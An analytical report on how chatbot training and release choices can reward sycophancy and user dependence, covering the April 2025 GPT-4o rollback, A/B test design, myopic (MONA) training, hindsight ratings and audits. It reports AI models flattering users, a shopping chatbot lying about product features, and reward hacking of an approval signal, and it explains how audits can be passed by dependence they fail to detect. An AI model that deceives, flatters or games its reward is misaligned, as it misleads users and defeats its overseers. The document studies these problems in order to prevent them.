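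The number of tests also matters. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, found that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Most of these presumably have nothing to do with how a chatbot talks, and test results are only one of several things that companies consider before a launch. Still, many small decisions that favor the same kind of change could add up to a large change in the product that no one intended.

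### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a release decision going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI has published an account of it, and two newspapers have added details from current and former employees.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model did well in offline tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in an A/B test seemed to like the model, while some of the company's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the expert testers' impressions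 and released the update.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

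In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether users of the new version came back more often. The claim that they did comes from a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

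The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. The company released it anyway. After complaints, it went back to GG, a version from late March that also had this problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them.

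In the Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that a shift toward one-click feedback from users in training GPT-4o had helped make the model sycophantic. The shift had also raised daily active users by what someone who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. According to a longer text of the story, which Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, much of the feedback came from showing ChatGPT users pairs of responses millions of times a day and asking which they preferred. OpenAI distilled the answers into a training signal. People involved called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization."

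According to the same story, early versions trained heavily on these signals were not much better at science or reasoning, but people liked them far more than expected on a public site where visitors compare models. Some staff warned that relying too much on the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them for later updates.

If the employees' accounts are right, OpenAI's outer selection included retention among its metrics. The company released HH partly because users were more likely to return daily, over the objections of people who had noticed that its replies were geared toward prolonging conversations. We can't tell from this episode how much difference retention made. Users also preferred HH, and its training had already rewarded their approval, so the company might well have picked it without looking at return visits. In the study assistant example, HH resembles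 the flattering hook, which wins on both ratings and visits, rather than the plain hook, which wins only on visits. None of these accounts reports a test of whether HH made people more dependent than the version it replaced.

### How the design of a test sets its horizon

A company that selects versions by experiment also decides, often without realizing it, how far into the future a version's effects can count in its favor. This horizon depends on whether the test assigns students or sessions to versions, how long it runs and what it measures. The table compares the version that always leaves hooks with the one that always teaches, assuming that students who return do so the next day.

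| What the test measures | Hook version | Teaching version |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, each student assigned to one version | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Total of ratings per student over 7 days | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| Sessions per student over 2 days | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| Sessions per student over 7 days | 2.94 | 1.98 |
| Share of sessions followed by a return, students assigned | 79% | 50% |
| Share of sessions followed by a return, sessions assigned | 73% | 69% |

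The second row is easy to overlook. Even if a team ignores usage and counts only thumbs-up ratings, adding them up per student instead of averaging them per reply again favors the version with more visits. The hook version has the higher total from the fourth day on.

In the last row, the company picks a version at random for every session, so each student uses both. Students whom the hook has made dependent then return to the teaching version as often as to the hook version, and the test credits both versions with those visits. The gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to 4, but it doesn't disappear, because the test still counts the next visit, which a hook makes more likely. Only a test that randomizes by session and ignores return visits has a horizon as short as that of single-session training. On ratings, such a test would favor the teaching version by 0.75 to 0.70.

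Some companies' methods come close to this. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) describes assigning people by "user-day," which means drawing a new random set of users each day. For long experiments, this gives more precise results than following the same people. The paper recommends considering it when experimenters aren't concerned with detecting learning effects and don't mind users' experience changing from day to day. An assistant whose manner changed overnight would annoy some students, so a company might accept this for a test but not for long.

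A short test may not limit the damage, because its results can be used to predict long-term use. Sigerson and colleagues report that typical tests last between 3 days and 3 months, and their standard problem is using a 7-day test to predict daily active users six months later. They add that changes to a chatbot may present a similar problem. Effects on return visits are particularly slow to appear. On social media, a change in ranking can take around a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If such an effect approaches its final size exponentially, a week-long test would capture only about 15 percent of it.

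But a small effect is enough to choose between versions if it is in the right direction. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the decision after two weeks agreed with the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. Workshop participants also found it hard to find a better predictor of the later effect on a metric than the early effect on the same metric. So a company that ships whichever version has more return visits after a week will usually ship the one that would have had more after two months. Sigerson and colleagues caution that systematic evidence is scarce, because few companies run long tests and the changes they follow for a long time aren't typical.

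The exceptions mostly concern quality. Facebook removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a randomly chosen group. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example follows the same pattern. The same trade-off applies to tests. Longer tests would catch more replies that disappoint students within a month, but would also give hooks more time to work.

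Short tests are also biased toward heavy users, since anyone who doesn't visit during the test can't be in it. If the study assistant has long been leaving hooks, its heavy users are mostly dependent students, whose ratings and return rates in the two-state example are the same under either version. The test would then be unlikely to detect an advantage in a new version that teaches.

### Measuring what users have learned

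When one group of students returns more often than another, the cause may be tonight's reply or the combined effect of all the earlier ones, which is where dependence comes from. Google faced a similar problem with search ads, because a change in ads affects clicks immediately and also teaches people, over months, to notice or ignore ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to isolate what people have learned.

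One method is to add a post-period, in which both groups get the same treatment after the test. Any difference that remains must come from what they experienced before. Suppose the study assistant's two groups spend three sessions with different versions, then both get the teaching version for the fourth. Among students still attending, 82 percent of those who had the hook version return after the fourth session, compared with 50 percent of the others. Since the fourth session is the same for both groups, the difference comes from dependence that the hooks created earlier.

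A post-period gives no results until the test is over, which can take months. The other method avoids the wait. The company gives one group the new version every day and keeps a large pool of people on the old one. Each day it draws a few people at random from the pool to try the new version for that day only. The first group is used to the new version and the day's draw is not, so comparing them shows learned behavior as it develops.

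Using these methods, Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's willingness to click on ads gradually moved toward a new level, which was higher or lower depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) note that the approach can also measure user learning outside advertising.

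Visits alone can't show whether students depend on the assistant, so a company could use the post-period to give both groups a worksheet to do without it. The company should include students who have stopped using the assistant, since some may have left the teaching version because they learned enough to work on their own.

Google also used its results to build a model that predicts the learned effect from short-term measurements, and made that prediction one of its criteria for judging new experiments. For ads, this rewarded quality. A study-assistant company that did the same with return visits could efficiently find the version that makes students dependent fastest, though the same measurements would also let it reject that version.

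### Retention in companies' stated goals

Public statements about engagement often don't specify whether they apply to training, to the choice between model versions, or only to product design. OpenAI mentioned all three in its 2025 statements.

In its August 2025 statement on how it defines success, OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also announced a change to the product's design that reminds users to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI tracks whether users return, and the statement doesn't rule out using those figures as a training reward or to choose between model versions.

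OpenAI addressed the choice between versions more directly in its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o episode. It committed to treating problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI says it also adjusted its training process so that user feedback would not influence future models too strongly.

A team with a target for daily users has a reason to look at daily users when it chooses a model version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, according to Schechner and colleagues, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals." Neither instruction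 mentions hooks or flattery, and a team could meet both by making the product faster and more accurate.

Letting testers veto a release is only a partial fix. Suppose the study assistant's testers reject any version that leaves hooks in more than 10 percent of its replies, and the company then picks the remaining version with the most return visits. It will tend to pick one just under the limit. The veto caps the number of hooks, but choosing by return visits still favors versions with more of them.

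To remove that push, the company would have to choose between versions on other grounds, such as average ratings, teachers' judgments or what students can do alone. It might keep return visits only as an alarm, since a sudden fall can mean something is broken. It would need to interpret the alarm with care, because replacing the hook version with the teaching version cuts sessions per student by 57 percent. If the company treated every large fall as a fault, it would put the hooks back.

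## What is lost when long-run effects earn no credit

A company that keeps retention out of its rewards, its overseers' forecasts and its release decisions also loses information about which replies help people. A lesson, a push to practice every day or a blunt remark about a bad business plan can help someone weeks later. Under MONA, a reply earns credit for such benefits only if the overseer foresees them.

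### Benefits that nobody foresees

Suppose the study assistant sometimes spends a session using a number line to teach what fractions are, instead of teaching the method for tonight's problem. Independent students rate this session only 0.70, because the worksheet takes longer. But they follow later explanations better, and they rate every later lesson 0.95 instead of 0.80. They still return with probability 0.5.

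If only one session counts, the number-line lesson is worth less than the ordinary one (0.70 versus 0.80). With no limit on sessions, starting with the number line and then teaching ordinary lessons is worth 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.95 / 0.5) = 1.65, compared with 1.60 for ordinary lessons throughout.

If a MONA overseer gives ordinary lessons an approval of 0.20, the number-line lesson needs more than 0.30 to win. An overseer who sees it as just another lesson also gives it 0.20, so it scores 0.90 against 1.00 and loses. Each training update then makes the lesson rarer, until the company has hardly any examples left from which to learn that it worked.

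A longer horizon wouldn't make the number-line lesson the best choice in this case. Over three sessions, the number-line lesson is worth 1.41 and the ordinary lesson 1.40, but the plain hook is worth 1.42. Any horizon long enough to reveal the number-line lesson's benefit also favors the hook. A path-specific objective could in principle credit that benefit without crediting the hook, if the company knew enough about how students change.

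How much a company loses by giving long-run effects no credit depends on what its overseers already know about those effects. An experienced teacher may understand the value of number lines, and most people can foresee that criticism of a business plan might save its owner money. It is much harder to predict which of two reminders will get a particular person to practice the piano every day, and a record of what people did after each reminder would help answer that.

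Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss. They think MONA might never have learned the most famous move of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, because even top players at first took it for a blunder. However, the reward in Go measures exactly what the designers wanted, so a surprising move that leads to more wins is good. The same may not be true of a surprising reply that leads to more return visits.

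### Rating a reply after the outcome

Overseers can also make mistakes that the assistant encourages. Someone who rates a shopping assistant's advice right away has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can raise its rating by making that guess too hopeful. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating later, through a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator sees this outcome before rating the conversation.

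The main tests used a simulated shop, where a chatbot helped customers choose among three products. The chatbot had access to the products' features, and customers had to ask about them. A customer got a utility of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

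When trained on immediate ratings, a small Llama model learned to please customers and mislead them. In one example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two products had that resolution, when none did. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' average utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting it.

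Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two trained chatbots. They rated the service on a five-point scale after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

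The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The replies were written in advance, the purchases were imaginary, and participants had a specific requirement to check, which is far easier than judging a term of tutoring.

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight becomes more accurate the further it reaches. Suppose evaluators see $N$ steps of what follows. The difference in utility that they observe between two policies then differs from the true one by at most

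$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, fifty steps leave an error of at most about 0.05. But the proof treats the user's preferences as fixed. If the assistant can change them, as in Carroll and colleagues' model, more hindsight can mean more steps scored by someone the assistant has already changed.

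Farquhar and colleagues discuss this work in the MONA paper. They think hindsight remedies single-step reward hacking but makes multi-step reward hacking possible again. They point to their loan experiment, in which a model learned to hack an approval signal based on a frozen model's later decisions. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they expect relying on foresight to be safer, with sycophancy addressed in other ways, such as scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone).

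Each argument applies to a different kind of harm. In the simulated shop, the customer wants 8K resolution both before and after the purchase, and the chatbot has finished its work before the outcome arrives. The outcome therefore exposes a lie, and the chatbot can't cover it up. The same is true of a wrong homework answer or a message that the user regrets sending. A study assistant, however, keeps talking to the student during the weeks that hindsight is supposed to cover, and it may change how the student judges the result.

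Students rate the flattering hook at 0.85 tonight. Suppose the company asks again a week later, and the 80 percent who are still independent give the same rating. The lesson's 0.80 is then higher than the hook's average only if the newly dependent students lower their rating below 0.60. They might if they have just failed a worksheet alone, but if the assistant has helped them all week, they may not have noticed any problem. Hindsight ratings would work better if the company gave every student an unaided worksheet and showed them the result before asking.

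### Satisfaction over months

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction," which is the opposite of a myopic remedy. OpenAI didn't define long-term satisfaction there, and the change could expose dependence or reward it, based on the definition used.

A later satisfaction survey could expose dependence if something eventually shows users what they have lost. A student who enjoyed getting answers without explanations all winter and then failed an exam in June would probably give a lower score in July. Satisfaction can also fall without such a shock. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A survey about enjoyment could detect that decline, while the number of return visits might rise.

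A dependent user can be sincerely satisfied. Someone who has stopped writing their own messages may never have to write one unaided, and may consider the assistant a great convenience. A survey limited to whether the assistant is helpful would then record high satisfaction for as long as the dependence lasts.

The company also has to decide whom to ask. In the two-state example, about 125 of every 1,000 students who start with the version that always leaves hooks are still attending at the eleventh session, compared with 1 of every 1,000 who start with the teaching version. Nearly all of those 125 are dependent. A survey of current users would miss almost everyone who left because they could manage alone. If the company counted satisfied long-term users instead of averaging their answers, the count could favor the hook version by 125 to 1.

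Satisfaction is also hard to shift measurably. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from industry and academia, including representatives of seven large platforms. In 2018, a major change to Facebook's post ranking raised the number of users who reported the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5 percent. Broader measures, such as well-being, typically moved by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months of a ranking change.

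A company needs about 6,300 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 to detect a difference of 0.01. The largest chatbot companies could collect that many, but a team that has to choose between versions within two weeks may be tempted to use return visits instead. Return visits are plentiful, and OpenAI already treats them as a sign of usefulness.

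### Return visits as a sign of value

There is a serious argument for trusting return visits. People often keep scrolling on impulse, but opening an app again the next day can involve more thought. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, a 2022 paper, models a user with an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. The forward-looking side decides whether the platform is worth using, given that impulse may prolong the session beyond what that side wants. A platform that exploits impulse too much can therefore lose the user altogether.

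Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to extract the considered part of the decision from the timing of visits. They assume that every session makes another visit more likely in two ways. A session that was merely hard to put down has an effect that fades fast, while a useful session has one that fades slowly. For a single user, the rate of visits at time $t$ is

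$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[\,a_{t'}\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + b_{t'}\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right], \qquad \beta_1 > \beta_2$$

Here $\mu$ is a base rate, and $t'$ runs over the times of past sessions. The number $a_{t'}$ measures the impulsive pull of a session, and $b_{t'}$ measures its usefulness. These two effects fade at rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits will reveal the effects of both usefulness and impulse. The platform can then recommend whatever it estimates to be most useful, without trying to maximize visits. On synthetic data, this achieved the highest possible usefulness. Recommending by a mixture of usefulness and impulse achieved little more than half as much once the two were even slightly opposed.

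The method relies on impulse fading faster than usefulness. When Agarwal and colleagues made the two fade equally fast, it could no longer separate them. They also say that they don't model long-term addictive behavior. The method would probably count dependence as usefulness, because the effect of dependence on visits also fades slowly. In the two-state example, a single plain hook raises the expected number of later sessions from 1.0 to 2.6, even if the assistant teaches whenever it can afterward. The added visits come from students who keep returning, which the method would count as lasting usefulness.

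Agarwal and colleagues also warn against maximizing daily active users, because a platform could do so by making every session hard to stop. So their proposal is narrower than treating retention as success.

Evidence from real platforms more directly supports giving credit for long-run effects. Most participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe believed that many measures of content quality raise retention in the long run, though they often lower engagement at first. The Facebook test mentioned earlier, in which removing quality signals lowered activity after two years, fits this view. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began to include watch time. Clicks fell at first, and retention later rose.

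These results show that a short horizon can favor content that people tire of. They don't show that the users who stayed were better off, because the platforms measured activity. Facebook's quality signals included ratings by professional reviewers, who scored content without waiting to see whether anyone came back. The two-year comparison showed that quality signals were useful, but Facebook didn't need long-run data to score each post. A chatbot company could likewise use long-run comparisons to check its overseers' judgment, without using them to score each response.

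### Planning within a conversation

For chatbots, the best evidence for looking ahead covers a much shorter period. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models trained on single replies often guess what the user wants instead of asking. A clarifying question helps only later, so a rater who sees one reply may prefer a confident guess.

To credit the question, Wu and colleagues simulate the next few turns with a language model playing the user. They score the whole conversation on how well it achieves the user's goal, add a model's rating of how interactive it was, and subtract a penalty for length. The reward for the reply is the average score across the simulated continuations.

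In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model assumes that the user wants capital letters and common words removed, and its final program fails. The trained model first asks about these details, and its final program works. A judge that looked only at single replies preferred the wrong guess because it looked more complete, but the question came out ahead when replies were judged by simulated continuations of the conversation.

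Across writing, coding and mathematics tasks, the trained model's task performance was on average 18.5 percent higher than that of the best untrained version. Some absolute gains were small. Mathematics accuracy, for example, rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent. In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent.

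The study with people compared the trained model with untrained ones, so it can't show how much of the gain came from simulating future turns. A separate test on simulated document editing isolated that effect, and training on the same kinds of score without simulating future turns gave worse documents and longer conversations. The longer horizon also had a drawback. On a different set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53 percent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 percent, but it answered clear questions directly only 72 percent of the time, down from 90 percent.

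A study assistant couldn't use this reward unchanged. If the user's goal is the correct answer to 5/6 − 1/3, a bare "1/2" achieves it in very few words. The company could instead end the conversation by having the student solve a new problem alone, then score the result. That would measure some of the benefit of teaching within a single conversation, but not whether the student still remembers the method next week.

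### What it costs the company

A system trained with MONA will almost always collect less measured reward than one trained to maximize the total. Some of that loss is harmless. In the loan experiment, the MONA model scored about as well as any model could without using the applicant's nationality, so the extra reward under ordinary training came from information the model wasn't supposed to use. But the loss can also be real, as in most of Jiang and colleagues' negotiation games, where the myopic chatbot did worse than the version whose labels predicted how the conversation would end. Neither experiment involved tutoring, where the size of the loss is unknown.

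Careful overseers also cost money. The closest available price comes from Wu and colleagues, who paid crowd workers $10 per conversation, or a little over $20 an hour. At $20 an hour, judging a reply for three minutes costs $1, so a million judgments would cost $1 million. Teachers would charge more, and the company would also have to follow students for months to check whether the teachers' forecasts were accurate. A large developer could easily afford this, but the maker of a small study app might not be able to.

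The commercial cost is harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues collected several experiments in which social media platforms gave some users a feed sorted mostly by time instead of by predicted engagement. Over three months in 2020, users with the time-sorted feed spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. Twitter users in a similar long-running experiment saw about 38 percent fewer posts per day.

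Those figures probably exaggerate what a company would lose by giving up long-run credit, because the platforms also removed predictions of immediate clicks and likes. A closer comparison is Kuaishou, whose long-horizon recommender raised app openings and daily active users by less than half a percent. A similar platform might lose about that much by giving up such a recommender. None of these figures comes from a chatbot or measures how many people left for a competitor.

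A company can fall behind a competitor even if no user switches. Suppose two companies each sign up 1,000 students, and one always teaches while the other always leaves hooks. The company that leaves hooks will host 70 percent of all sessions. If the companies earn money from advertising or charge by use, this puts pressure on the teaching company to copy its competitor. If they sell to schools that compare how well students work unaided, the teaching company has the advantage.

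### Stopping at the end of the conversation

A company could recover some of these losses by, for example, crediting a reply for what happens later in the same conversation but not for anything after it. The assistant could then learn to ask what the student has already tried, which Wu and colleagues' results suggest is valuable, without earning credit for bringing the student back tomorrow.

Adding up ratings within the conversation would reward teasers, such as the reply in the earlier example that holds back part of an explanation. Giving the whole conversation a single score, with a penalty for length, avoids this because a teaser then scores lower than a complete explanation whether or not the student follows up. Suppose a complete explanation scores 0.80. If the student asks for the missing part, the conversation reaches the same result with an extra turn, so it scores slightly less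 than 0.80. If the student doesn't ask, they leave with an incomplete explanation, which scores 0.75.

The company would also have to define where a conversation ends. Many people keep one chat open for weeks and add to it whenever they need help. If training treats that chat as a single conversation, hooks can once again earn credit for return visits. A time limit of a few hours would prevent this.

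### Using outcomes only for audits

Another compromise is to measure long-run outcomes but use them only to check each version and block bad ones, never to calculate a reward. Cunningham and colleagues describe how platforms often keep a randomly chosen group of users on an old version for six to twelve months and compare them with everyone else. A study-assistant company could do the same, at the end give both groups a worksheet to complete without the assistant, and withdraw the new version if its students did worse.

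Such an audit could also correct the overseers. If students who happened to get number-line lessons did unusually well, the overseers could learn to approve those lessons in future. Outcomes would then influence approval, but the outcome is what students can do alone, and it affects approval through an explanation that a teacher can examine.

OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to block releases over behavior problems is a kind of veto. A veto becomes less reliable when a company uses it repeatedly, even though it looks safer than a training signal because it only removes things. Suppose a version that makes students dependent has a 20 percent chance of passing an audit, because the sample is small or the worksheet misses the skill they have lost. If the team makes minor changes after each failure and tries again, the chance that at least one of five such versions passes is 67 percent,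 assuming that each has the same independent chance. This can happen without anyone intending it if the team keeps trying until a version passes.

Over many releases, the company also builds new versions from those that survived. Detectable tendencies to cause dependence disappear, while those the audit can't detect carry over. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They add that training usually exploits such a weakness more efficiently than evolution does. Vetoes also favor undetectable forms of dependence, but they should do so more slowly than training, since each veto decision supplies only a pass or a fail.

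A company can slow this down by limiting how often a team may resubmit a version and changing the worksheet each time. It can also require the team to find out why a version failed before trying again. This makes a real repair more likely, but a team that knows exactly what the audit measures can also more easily fit the next version to it.

Repeated audits gradually become a target, so the choice of outcome to measure matters almost as much as it does in training. Years of vetoes based on worksheets that students complete unaided would favor versions that prepare students for worksheets, perhaps at the expense of curiosity or other subjects. This distortion would be much milder than favoring versions that students can't do without.
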